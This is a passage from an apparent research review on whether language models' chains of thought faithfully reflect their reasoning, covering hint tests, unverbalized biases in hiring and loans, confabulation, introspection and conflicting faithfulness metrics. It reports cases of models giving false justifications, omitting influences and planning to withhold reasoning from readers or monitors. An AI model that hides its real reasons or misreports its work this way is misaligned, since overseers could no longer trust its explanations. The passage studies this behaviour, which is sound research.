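Two answers that look contradictory may both be reasonable if the question is ambiguous. Arcuschin et al. used a model to filter out ambiguous questions, and one of them checked 200 of the surviving pairs by hand and judged 2.0% ambiguous. A second person put the figure at 1.5%. Ambiguity therefore can't explain a rate of 13%, but it could explain all of the cases in the best models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking gave contradictory answers to one pair of questions comparing the areas of Mérida and Pavlohrad, and published figures for Mérida range from 27 to 59 square kilometres. R1 answered no when asked whether Carson City is north of Cape May County, and no again when asked the reverse. For the first question, it required the city to be north of every part of the county, which is at least a possible reading.

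Random noise is easier to rule out as an explanation. With ten responses to each question, a model that guessed at random would show a gap of at least 50 percentage points in a given direction on about 2% of pairs. Few of those pairs would count as unfaithful, because random guessing produces no general leaning. When Arcuschin et al. collected 100 responses per question from the eight models with low rates of unfaithfulness, an average of 77% of the unfaithful pairs still qualified. Making GPT-4o-mini's choice of tokens more or less random hardly changed its rate of unfaithfulness.

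Missing knowledge plays a part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking compared the release dates of two Indian films, *Taal* and *Puratchikkaaran*. When asked whether *Taal* came out later, it said yes in all 25 responses, and when asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* came out later, it said yes in 23 of 25. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but dated *Puratchikkaaran* before or after that year, whichever fit its answer. When asked directly for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*, the model with thinking turned off replied that it had no specific information. Ignorance explains why the date varied, but not why it nearly always supported a yes answer. The model expressed some doubt about the date in about a third of its thinking texts, but in none of its final responses.

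There is also some evidence that the leaning exists before the reasoning starts. Arcuschin et al. trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations while it processed the prompt, to predict how often it would say yes to a given category of question. The best probe explained about two-thirds of the variation between categories it hadn't seen in training. They selected it from probes at many layers and positions, which inflates the result, and they did not test whether changing the activations would change the answers.

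### From many answers to a single one

The two questions in a pair differ only in the order of the names. If that order changes which facts or standards the model writes down, something besides the stated reasons affects its answers. This inference is sound for the set of responses as a whole and needs no access to the model's internals.

It doesn't show that any particular response is unfaithful. At least one of two contradictory answers is usually right, and its reasoning may be good, like the comparison of latitudes in the river example. Even a wrong answer may follow from the written reasoning. When Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that *The Great Hunt* has 800 pages, that figure may well have determined its answer. If so, the chain was causally faithful, and the model's leaning toward one answer influenced which figure it wrote. That would be closer to the nudged reasoning that Macar and colleagues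 describe than to arguing for an answer already chosen. Editing the page count in the text would help test whether the answer depended on it.

### Shortcuts in hard mathematics

The second kind of unfaithfulness occurs within a single solution. Arcuschin et al. gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam exam, a very difficult mathematics competition for university students, and looked for illogical steps presented as valid. They considered only solutions with the right final answer, to exclude most ordinary failures. A model judged each step using eight questions, and a researcher then reviewed every solution it flagged.

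They found such shortcuts in 13 of the 69 correct solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote without thinking, 5 of the 114 it wrote with thinking, and 2 of R1's 172. In one problem, Claude had to sum a quantity over all triangles with whole-number sides. It wrote that 2 + 4 + 8 + … equals −2, although that sum grows without limit, and still arrived at the correct answer of 17/21. In another, it had to find every positive whole number *n* for which 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It tried one example for *n* = 2, which failed, and then wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" had excluded every *n* from 2 upwards. This problem comes from an exam held after Claude's training data ended, so Claude probably hadn't memorized the answer.

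The first case may not be unfaithful. The false sum is visible in the text, which may accurately record what the model did, so the clear fault is in the mathematics. The second solution is a better example of unfaithfulness because it refers to an examination that appears nowhere in the text.

A model might also make such errors without noticing. To test this, Arcuschin et al. had each model grade its own solutions in a new conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking found a clearly illogical step in all 13 of its solutions with shortcuts. They interpret this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of these errors. But the model also reported such a step in 40 of its 56 other solutions, so the result for the 13 is weak evidence of awareness. Also, a model that can find an error while grading may still have missed it while writing.

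### Errors corrected without comment

A model sometimes makes a mistake in its chain of thought and corrects it later without acknowledging it, which researchers call a restoration error. In a problem about a man who has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket, GPT-4o wrote *y* = 2 × *y* for the number in the basket. Two steps later it wrote *y* = 2 × 70 = 140, without mentioning the earlier equation, and went on to the right answer. Someone who followed the written steps literally would not have reached that answer, so the model must have used something other than those steps.

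The 2025 workshop paper by Arcuschin et al. listed restoration errors among its findings. The conference version leaves them out of the abstract and presents them in an appendix as a negative result. A judge had flagged between 0% and 2.1% of correct responses, depending on the model and problem set. Arcuschin et al. now say they found no evidence of restoration errors beyond cases where the models had probably seen the problems in training.

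Barez and colleagues, in a revision from November 2026, still count silent corrections as evidence of unfaithfulness and describe them as frequent in multi-step mathematics. Rates of about 2% or less don't support "frequent". But a derivation written for a memorized answer is still unfaithful, as in the 5! example. Memorization does limit how far the finding applies to problems the model has never seen. Some cases may also be slips of notation, since GPT-4o's corrected equation is visible in the text.

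### Unstated influences on hiring and lending

Reversed questions can reveal that an unstated factor exists, but researchers have to change one detail of the prompt at a time to identify it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) does this with naturally occurring prompts. In the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, it finds many more cases of unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. It also finds cases where the chain of thought gives no false reason but omits an important part of the decision.

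Social influences may matter most in practice. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models decide which job applicants to interview. The applications differed only in signs of race or gender, such as the applicant's name, and every prompt warned against bias. The models showed almost no bias when the prompts were short and simple. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female applicants.

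In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rates were 10 to 11 points higher for these groups. Karvonen and Marks read its reasoning for the 63 résumés where the decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and none of it acknowledged either. Some of these decisions might have changed between runs anyway, so this is again evidence about the set as a whole rather than about each case. In open-weight models, they also neutralized the directions in the activations that represent race and gender, and the gap fell to under 2.5 points. That makes it much more likely that the demographic information itself caused the gap.

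Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such influences. A language model reads a few applications, proposes factors that might matter, and writes two versions of each application that differ in one factor. The effect of a factor is the difference in approval rates:

Δ = approval rate with the factor − approval rate without it

A factor counts as an unverbalized bias if significantly more decisions change in one direction than in the other and the model cites the factor in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed. "Bias" here means any systematic influence, fair or not.

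The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names associated with Black Americans, mostly by 3 to 5 points. The search also found influences that nobody had proposed in advance. For example, the two Gemma models approved more loans when the application used formal language. The effects may not come only from the named factor, because rewriting an application can change other things too. The researchers discarded 42% of the proposed factors for this reason, and some faulty ones may have remained.

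Two loan applications, identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion, closely resemble the river example. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one on the grounds that the applicant's debts were too high for the income, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, belonging to a minority religion raised Claude's approval rate by 3.7 points, a net difference of about 90 loans. Religion was cited in 12.4% of the responses where Claude's decision changed. GPT-5.2 similarly dropped its stated principle when the genders in a self-driving car dilemma were reversed.

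Models differ greatly in which factors appear in their responses. One racial factor appeared in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. In loan decisions, Grok's responses often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, which the study counts as citing the factor. Grok therefore has few unverbalized biases on this measure, even where race or gender affected its decisions and its responses denied it.

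## Unfaithful reasoning and dishonest reasoning

In the professor example, the argument for C never mentions the professor who changed the answer. This omission may make the argument unfaithful, but calling it a lie is a stronger claim. To be dishonest, a model must also represent the truth in some form and then state or imply something else, either to mislead or at least knowingly.

People often confuse unfaithful reasoning with dishonest reasoning. In its summary of the hint tests, Anthropic wrote that reasoning models often hide their true thought processes, but the tests measured only whether the chains of thought mentioned the hints.

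### Definitions of lying and deception

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) describes the traditional view that people lie when they tell someone something they believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. A lie can turn out to be true. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner lies to his guards by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there. Staying silent is normally not a lie, because it involves no statement. Some philosophers don't require an intention to mislead, and Roy Sorensen counts any assertion of something the speaker doesn't believe as a lie.

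On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Deception has to succeed, but it doesn't require a false statement. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she truthfully answers that he has been ill for two weeks but leaves out their date the night before. Similarly, a model could use an argument containing only true statements about chemistry to deceive a user about why it chose C.

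It is hard to say what a network believes or intends, so Francis Ward and colleagues defined both by how an agent would act in other circumstances. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. An agent S deceives an agent T about a claim φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

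An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, so that it would be willing to switch to the other policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

In their example, a defender is weak 10% of the time and can stand firm or retreat. An attacker sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for the action that suits its strength, which for a weak defender is retreating. A weak defender who retreats is attacked and scores 1, while one who stands firm avoids an attack and scores 2. If the attacker were certain to stay away, the weak defender would retreat and score 3. It therefore stands firm to prevent the attack, and the attacker wrongly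 acts as though the defender were strong.

In the professor example, φ would be "the professor had no influence on this answer". The test for intention is whether the model would write the same argument if the user were certain to accept C regardless. The third condition is easy to meet, because an agent with no view about φ doesn't believe it either. A model that doesn't know why it chose C could therefore count as deceptive if it wrote the argument to persuade the user. Some philosophers similarly hold that a person who knows nothing about a bridge can deceive someone by persuading them that it is safe when it is dangerous.

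### Four combinations

Faithfulness and honesty can vary separately. In each of these cases the professor's line decides the answer:

| | Honest or sincere | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful reasoning | The model writes that it is relying on the professor, and tells the user so. | The model writes in its private reasoning that it will follow the professor but tell the user it worked out the chemistry. |
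| Unfaithful reasoning | The model doesn't represent the professor's influence, and writes a chemistry argument as its reason. | The model represents the professor's influence, but writes only a chemistry argument so that a monitor will think it reached C independently. |

A chain of thought in which a model plans a lie can be faithful, because it accurately describes what the model is doing. The false statement comes later, in the answer.

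Unfaithful but sincere reasoning resembles what psychologists call confabulation. According to *Stranger than Fiction*, people confabulate when they don't know the answer to a question, often about their own behaviour, but give one anyway without intending to deceive.

### Confabulation in people

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collected the best-known evidence that people do this. In one study, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it mattered.

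In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words. Some pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", made them more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never cited them, instead giving reasons like "My mother uses Tide". When the researchers asked specifically about the pairs, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably influenced their answers.

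Nisbett and Wilson also described an older experiment by Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Maier casually set one cord swinging, and people typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint afterwards, even under persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint instead of the swinging cord.

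Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging which causes would be plausible, without drawing on any memory of how they chose. In their best evidence, observers who had only read a description of an experiment predicted much the same influences that the participants reported, including the wrong ones, so the participants seemed to have no inside information. Šekrst and Geld describe a later experiment in which people chose a face, and the researchers secretly switched the faces before asking them to explain the choice. Many people didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they hadn't chosen.

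The stockings study has obvious weaknesses, and Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several. People may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The researchers also deliberately chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they often misjudged which influences would matter. Critics later reanalysed one of the other studies and found evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) noted that no research programme was continuing the work, even though Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies.

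*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the usual interpretation confuses the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On this view, someone could accurately describe comparing the stockings without knowing what had biased the comparison. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for something like this. As *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out, they doubted people's reports of why they do things, but not their reports of what they are attending to or feeling. Similarly, a chain of thought might correctly record the chemistry a model considered but miss the professor's influence on what it considered.

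### Whether models have access to their own reasons

When a user asks a model why it chose C, the model begins a new computation. It can write a convincing explanation without using any information about how it reached C. It can also read activations from earlier in the conversation, so an informed report is possible but not guaranteed.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out four requirements for a report to count as introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes. The second requirement excludes a model's report that it is a transformer if it says so only because it was trained to. Third, the information must come from inside the model, not from rereading its own output. Fourth, the model must represent the state as its own before reporting it. Lindsey could test this last requirement only indirectly.

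To test the other requirements, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on text in capitals, subtracted its activations on a control text, and added the difference to its activations in another conversation. Lindsey then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They reported detecting something before writing any text that could have revealed the concept.

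Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to explaining a past choice. The researchers inserted the irrelevant word "bread" as the model's reply, and the model called it an accident when asked about it. When they also added a representation of bread to the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. So a model's report about its earlier output can draw on its earlier activations. As in the switched-faces case, the model claimed a choice it never made.

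Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such experiments show that models monitor their own states. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with no change to its activations. Four open-weight models often classified these as injections too, even after instructions on how to tell them apart. The models may only have detected that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude models that Lindsey tested, so the result may not apply to them. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), by contrast, concludes that a model processes information about its internal state and regulates whether to express it before it answers.

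Researchers also compare models with outside observers, as Nisbett and Wilson did with people. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that can write a sentence and then correctly report its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. But a different model given the same prompt and sentence can infer the temperature just as well, so the first model needed no inside information.

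Singh and colleagues summarize a more encouraging experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models then accurately reported those weights, which an observer couldn't have guessed from the question. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing models reporting the reasons for a choice. But the models may have stored knowledge about their own habits during training without observing any particular decision. Such knowledge could also explain the small advantage that models' own explanations have in predicting their other answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence for privileged access as mixed.

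Models also have some knowledge of how well they know a fact. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models documents that contradicted facts they might have learned. For obscure facts, a model's stated confidence correlated only weakly (0.134) with whether it had known the right answer beforehand. Its written reasoning was even less informative about its decision. When a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different instructions, its two pieces of reasoning were almost as similar as when the answers agreed (0.784 against 0.817). Both could still be true, since different instructions can justify different answers from the same facts.

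### Evidence that would show dishonesty

One way to test for dishonesty is to check whether the model's activations represent that the professor's line changed its answer, as a dishonest model's would have to. A representation of the line itself is not enough, because any model that has read the line may have one. Singh and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that a model uses hidden states to judge the sentiment of a text, yet nobody thinks this shows it introspecting. The evidence would be stronger if suppressing the representation of influence changed what the model disclosed but not its answer.

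Researchers could also change the model's incentives. If the model mentions the professor only when it gains by doing so, or when the user will accept C anyway, it probably had the information all along. But telling a model to report hints can produce false reports, as Mehta found, so researchers need to include trials without a hint.

Anthropic ran a related experiment in which it rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. They often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers. The models may not have been trying to conceal the hints, even though it looks that way. They were rewarded for the answer, and nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that they gained anything by hiding the hint. They may have learned to go straight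 from the hint to the answer, and then written the sort of argument that usually accompanies an answer.

Asking the model directly whether the professor influenced its answer would produce a statement instead of an omission. A denial would be false and could be a lie. But the people who chose stockings also made false denials, and most of them were probably sincere. A denial is much stronger evidence of dishonesty if the model's own reasoning had already named the professor as the reason for its answer.

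### Admissions that never reach the answer

Private reasoning sometimes does contain such an admission. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight models gave the wrong answer suggested by a hint, and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for keywords related to the hint:

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
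| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case. It acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and 0.0% of its answers.

For this model, brevity explains most of the gap. When the hint was about an automated grader, 447 of 452 answers were just a letter. (Elsewhere the paper reports 422 such cases.) Young's prompts told the models to select exactly one answer, and a letter does that. An answer of "C" omits the reasoning about chemistry as well as the professor's hint. The model was also no more open about harmless hints. It mentioned the professor in its answers no more often than it mentioned unauthorized access to an answer key, though a model that was hiding something embarrassing would have more reason to hide the unauthorized access.

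Young emphasizes that cases with keywords only in the reasoning outnumber those with keywords only in the answer by 121 to 1. But short answers would produce a large imbalance even if the models concealed nothing. Some of the keywords, such as "source", "sequence" and "evaluation", could also appear in long reasoning unrelated to the hint. The hints were in the user's own prompt, so an answer could not hide that a hint existed, only that it had influenced the model.

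Young also read more than 60 cases closely, and some are harder to attribute to brevity. Step-3.5-Flash worked out that A was the right answer to an anatomy question, noted that the answer key listed C, wrote "I'll go with C", and answered "C". If the model was presenting C as true, it asserted something its own reasoning contradicted, which Sorensen would count as a lie. If it was only supplying the letter that seemed to be expected, it may not have been asserting anything about anatomy.

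When asked a question about diabetic patients and urinary catheters, DeepSeek's R1 favoured option B in its reasoning but chose D in a long final answer. The answer argued that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals on the catheter, but this argument appeared nowhere in the reasoning. Brevity can't explain the mismatch, because the answer added a new reason. However, the model may have come up with that reason while writing the answer, without planning to mislead.

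The most direct evidence is a sentence in which GPT-OSS-120B wrote that, to avoid confusion, it would not say outright in its final reasoning that D was false. Young calls this active suppression planning. The model evidently planned the omission knowingly, but its stated motive is only weak evidence that it intended to deceive. Young also didn't choose these cases at random, so they can't show how common such planning is.

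Young hypothesizes that the gap is mostly a side effect of training. Models rewarded only for correct answers may learn to use anything helpful in their reasoning and then present a clean result. To separate this from concealment, researchers could ask every model to justify its answer in three sentences. If a model had room for reasons but left out mainly the embarrassing hints, brevity would not explain the omissions well. Researchers could then change who the model thinks will read the answer.

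### Whether the difference matters

The right remedy depends on whether a model is confabulating or being dishonest. A confabulating model may not have the information it fails to report, so rewarding it for confessions could teach it to invent plausible ones. It would need better access to its own processing, or its overseers would need other evidence. A dishonest model has the information, so different incentives might get it to report what it knows, though punishing only the lies that overseers detect could teach it to lie more carefully. The distinction also affects blame. Few people would blame someone for not knowing why they preferred a pair of stockings, and a company that trained a model to conceal its reasons would deserve more criticism than one whose model had no access to them.

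The cause of the unfaithfulness matters much less to an overseer who has to act on a particular explanation. A user who treats the argument for C as independent support for the professor's opinion makes the same mistake whether the model confabulated or lied. Many philosophers use "mislead" for both intentional and unintentional cases, so the word describes the overseer's problem well.

The difference also matters when an overseer uses past explanations to predict future ones. A dishonest model might be candid in routine tests and conceal its reasons only when disclosing them would disadvantage it, so a good record would provide little reassurance. Confabulation can also follow a pattern. Nisbett and Wilson's participants left out causes that seemed implausible, and a model that learned to explain itself from human writing may leave out influences that people rarely admit to, such as an applicant's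 race.

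## Why the metrics disagree and how a metric can be tested

Studies often report a single percentage as a model's faithfulness. The main metrics behind such percentages change different things and look for different effects:

| Metric | What researchers change | What they observe | Notion it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering, filler tokens, adding mistakes | The chain of thought | Whether the answer changes | Causal faithfulness |
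| Paraphrasing | The wording of the chain | Whether the answer stays the same | Causal faithfulness (whether the meaning matters rather than the wording) |
| Mediation analysis | The prompt and the chain, separately | How far each moves the answer's probability | Causal faithfulness |
| Unlearning | The model's weights | Whether the answer without a chain changes | Mechanistic faithfulness |
| CC-SHAP | Which prompt tokens the model can see | Whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same tokens | Self-consistency |
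| Hint test | The prompt | Whether the chain mentions the hint that changed the answer | Completeness, for one factor |
| Concept changes | One concept in the question | Whether explanations cite the concepts that move the answer | Counterfactual faithfulness |
| Normalized simulatability gain | The question | How much an explanation helps an observer predict the new answer | Counterfactual faithfulness |

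Unlearning is the only parametric metric here, and most of the others are contextual.

### One chain with five verdicts

Suppose the argument for C in the professor example is that the right compound must contain nitrogen, and only C does. These are invented results for that chain on five of the metrics:

| Metric | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hint test | The professor's line changed the answer from B to C, and the chain doesn't mention it. | Fail |
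| Filler tokens | With dots in place of the chain, the probability of C falls from 0.90 to 0.70, and the model still answers C. | Fail |
| Adding mistakes | Someone changes the chain to read "only B contains nitrogen". The model continues from there and answers B. | Pass |
| Unlearning | After training to forget the sentence about nitrogen, the model answers B when it has no chain. | Pass |
| Simulatability gain | An observer predicts 12 of 20 answers to other chemistry questions without the chain and 16 with it, a gain of (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.50. | Good score |

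One explanation fits all five results. The professor's line draws the model's attention to C, and the model recalls the fact about nitrogen on its first pass. Together these are enough for it to choose C, so replacing the chain with dots doesn't change the answer. An argument for B outweighs the professor's line, so adding a mistake to the chain does change the answer. The choice of C that the model makes without the chain depends on the nitrogen fact, so the chain passes the unlearning test. The observer learns that nitrogen affects the model's answers, which helps with the other questions because none of them mentions a professor. If the researchers had included the original question without the professor's line, the observer would have wrongly predicted C.

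Each verdict is correct about what its metric measures. Even the two tests of causal faithfulness disagree, because one removes an argument and the other supplies an opposing one. That definition requires that changing the steps would change the answer, but it doesn't specify which change. The yes-or-no format also contributes to the disagreement. On a graded version of the filler-token test, the chain would score 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, which indicates some dependence instead of none.

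### Different tests on the same models

Parcalabescu and Frank compared eight tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%. The 65% comes from a test of explanations written after the answer, but the tests of its chains of thought alone still ranged from 1% to 58%. They also disagreed about whether the base model or its chat version was more faithful:

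| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Hint test | 1% | 38% |
| Paraphrasing | 47% | 71% |
| Early answering | 53% | 27% |
| Filler tokens | 57% | 27% |
| Adding mistakes | 58% | 18% |

The pattern suggests that the chat version changes its answers less readily. A chain passes the last three tests only if the answer changes, but it passes the paraphrasing test only if the answer stays the same. It also passes this version of the hint test whenever the hint has no effect. GPT-2, the extreme case, hardly ever changed its answer on this task, so it scored 100% on the hint and paraphrasing tests and 0% on the other three.

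Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness, because the tests compare a model's outputs only with each other, not with the computation that produced the answer. A model's answers and explanations might come from separate parts of the network that happen to agree, and a deceptive model might make them agree on purpose. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore say that all the tests, including their own CC-SHAP, measure only self-consistency, though they think CC-SHAP gets closer to the model's internals than the others.

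The argument is strongest against tests of explanations written after the answer. If editing a chain of thought changes the answer to match the edit, that is direct evidence of causal faithfulness, though it reveals little about the computation within each forward pass.

When a model predicts its own behaviour, self-consistency may be all that faithfulness requires. *Position* treats faithful self-description as a special case of self-consistency, in which the model's description has to agree with what it does. For example, if a model writes that it would refuse one request but not another, and then refuses the first and grants the second, its description was accurate. Researchers need to check nothing further unless the description also made a claim about the model's internals. *Position* allows for claims of this kind too, such as a model's account of why changing certain activations changes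 its output, which researchers can check by changing the activations.

It is doubtful that self-consistency is even necessary for faithfulness, though Parcalabescu and Frank consider it so. GPT-5.2's statement that it had chosen "arbitrarily" in a dilemma may have been true even if its next answer followed no pattern. The disagreement between the tests doesn't favour the self-consistency thesis either, because we should expect them to agree as much if they all measured a single property called self-consistency as if they all measured faithfulness. There seem to be several kinds of consistency, just as there are several kinds of faithfulness.

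### Chains that fail the hint test but pass another

Zaman and Srivastava took chains that had failed the hint test and ran the filler-token and unlearning tests on them. These are the results for two small models on school science questions, with the professor as the hint:

| Model | Passed the filler-token test | Passed the unlearning test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 531 of 1,181 (45%) | 239 of 711 (34%) |
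| Llama 3.2 3B | 61 of 158 (39%) | 54 of 83 (65%) |

Many chains that never present the professor as an influence therefore pass another common test. For larger models, up to 72% of the failing chains passed the filler-token test when black squares marked the suggested answer, but almost none passed when the answer was in metadata, except for Qwen3-32B on one dataset.

The two tests also rank Gemma and Llama in opposite orders. Almost no chain can pass both tests, which makes this disagreement less surprising. A chain passes the filler-token test if the model gives a different answer without it, whereas the unlearning test applies only if the model gives the same answer without it. The two conditions aren't exact opposites, because the model sees dots in place of the chain in the first test and nothing in the second. Passing the filler-token test therefore means that the model needed the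 chain, while passing the unlearning test means that the model could do without the chain but the chain names knowledge the model used.

Some of these chains shouldn't have failed the hint test. On a sample that people also labelled, Zaman and Srivastava's judge detected only 31% of the chains that presented the hint as an influence. When they repeated the other two tests on chains that contained no words from the hint, the overall results hardly changed.

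Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. They also call it plausibility-based, because a chain can pass by mentioning a hint that didn't cause the model's answer. But the test covers only cases where the answer switched to the hinted option after researchers added the hint, so a chain should pass this way mainly when the answer switched by chance. The test also requires the chain to mention a particular cause, which is different from requiring it to sound convincing.

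### Three judges of the same chains

Researchers who all use the hint test can still get different results, because someone has to decide whether a chain acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed an open-weight model's answer:

- A set of 38 keyword patterns counted 74.4% of the chains as faithful.
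- The same patterns, followed by a vote among three language models on the chains the patterns missed, counted 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, counted 69.7%.

(The figure for keywords alone is uncertain. The paper's results for each type of hint imply about 82% overall, not 74.4%.)

The disagreement was worst for the professor's opinion. Young's combined method, with keywords and a panel of models, accepted 97.3% of these chains and Sonnet accepted 53.9%:

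| | Sonnet: faithful | Sonnet: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Combined method: faithful | 1,095 | 883 |
| Combined method: unfaithful | 2 | 54 |

They agreed on 1,149 of the 2,034 cases, or 56.5%. Two judges with these acceptance rates would agree on 53.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

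A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For hints about an automated grader, it was 0.42.

Young attributes most of the gap to the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. In one typical chain, the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and writes "I also arrive at B". The keyword patterns accept this chain because it mentions the professor, but Sonnet rejects it because the model treats the professor's opinion as incidental. Young thinks both readings are defensible, and the mention is enough for a monitor that only needs to know that the model saw an authority's opinion. But the study includes only cases where adding the hint changed the answer, so the claim to have reached B independently is probably false. The chain would mislead a reader who wants to know why the model chose B, even though it mentions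 the real cause.

The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 under the combined method, with 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, but with only 12 models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.90.

The three classifiers measured different things, each of which could have a definite value, so the results don't establish Young's conclusion that faithfulness isn't an objective property of a model. All three also used only the text, so none of them measured whether the model relied on the hint. At most, Sonnet assessed whether the chain presented the hint as a reason. The results do show that a percentage from a hint test means little unless the researchers say exactly what counted as an acknowledgement.

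### Training models towards one metric

If two metrics measure the same thing, training a model to do better on one should improve its score on the other. Sun and colleagues tested this with three small models, two sets of multiple-choice questions and six metrics. They left out the hint test because its results depend so much on how researchers identify acknowledgements. For each question, a model wrote several chains, and the researchers scored these on one metric. They then trained the model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer the best chain to the worst. The transfer from metric *i* to metric *j* is:

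δ(*i*, *j*) = score on *j* after training towards *i* − score on *j* before training

These are the shares of cases in which the second score improved. The contextual metrics used for training were the four that edit the chain:

| Trained towards | Measured on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Contextual metrics, including CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 (85%) |
| A contextual metric | Unlearning | 40 of 48 (83%) |
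| A contextual metric | A different metric that edits the chain | 96 of 144 (67%) |

Sun and colleagues conclude that gains on the parametric metric transfer more consistently than gains on contextual metrics. The first two rows support this only weakly, because they are almost equal and the first omits five cases, all from one combination of model and training method on one dataset. With those cases included, the first row's figure could be anywhere from 78% to 87%.

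The sizes of the gains are better evidence. On one dataset, training towards the filler-tokens metric improved the unlearning score about 83% as much as direct training did, while training towards the adding-mistakes metric improved it only about a fifth as much. The third row also supports the conclusion, since training towards one chain-editing metric often failed to improve another.

Adding mistakes and paraphrasing seem to conflict. When the researchers trained models to do better on adding mistakes, the paraphrasing score fell in 8 of 12 cases. This may be because a model does well on adding mistakes if its answer is sensitive to changes in the text, but does well on paraphrasing if its answer is stable. The researchers also merged a Llama model trained to do better on early answering with one trained to do better on filler tokens. The merged model's scores on these metrics rose from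 0.12 and 0.15 to about 0.38 each, but rewording its reasoning affected its answers more than before. It may have become more sensitive to changes in its text in general, including those that shouldn't matter.

Some of the improvement that the metrics share may come from better chains in general rather than from greater faithfulness. For example, when Qwen2.5-7B had to choose a good strategy for improving health, it chose a spa trip, but its original chain cast doubt on how much a spa trip would improve health. After training, the chain linked the spa trip to the health benefits of rest. A chain that supports its answer will do better on several tests, because the model is more likely to depend on it. Accuracy on that dataset also rose by 6 to 8 percentage points on average. Researchers could measure how much of the transfer comes from better chains in general by comparing these models with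 others trained on randomly chosen chains.

### Explanations with known faithfulness

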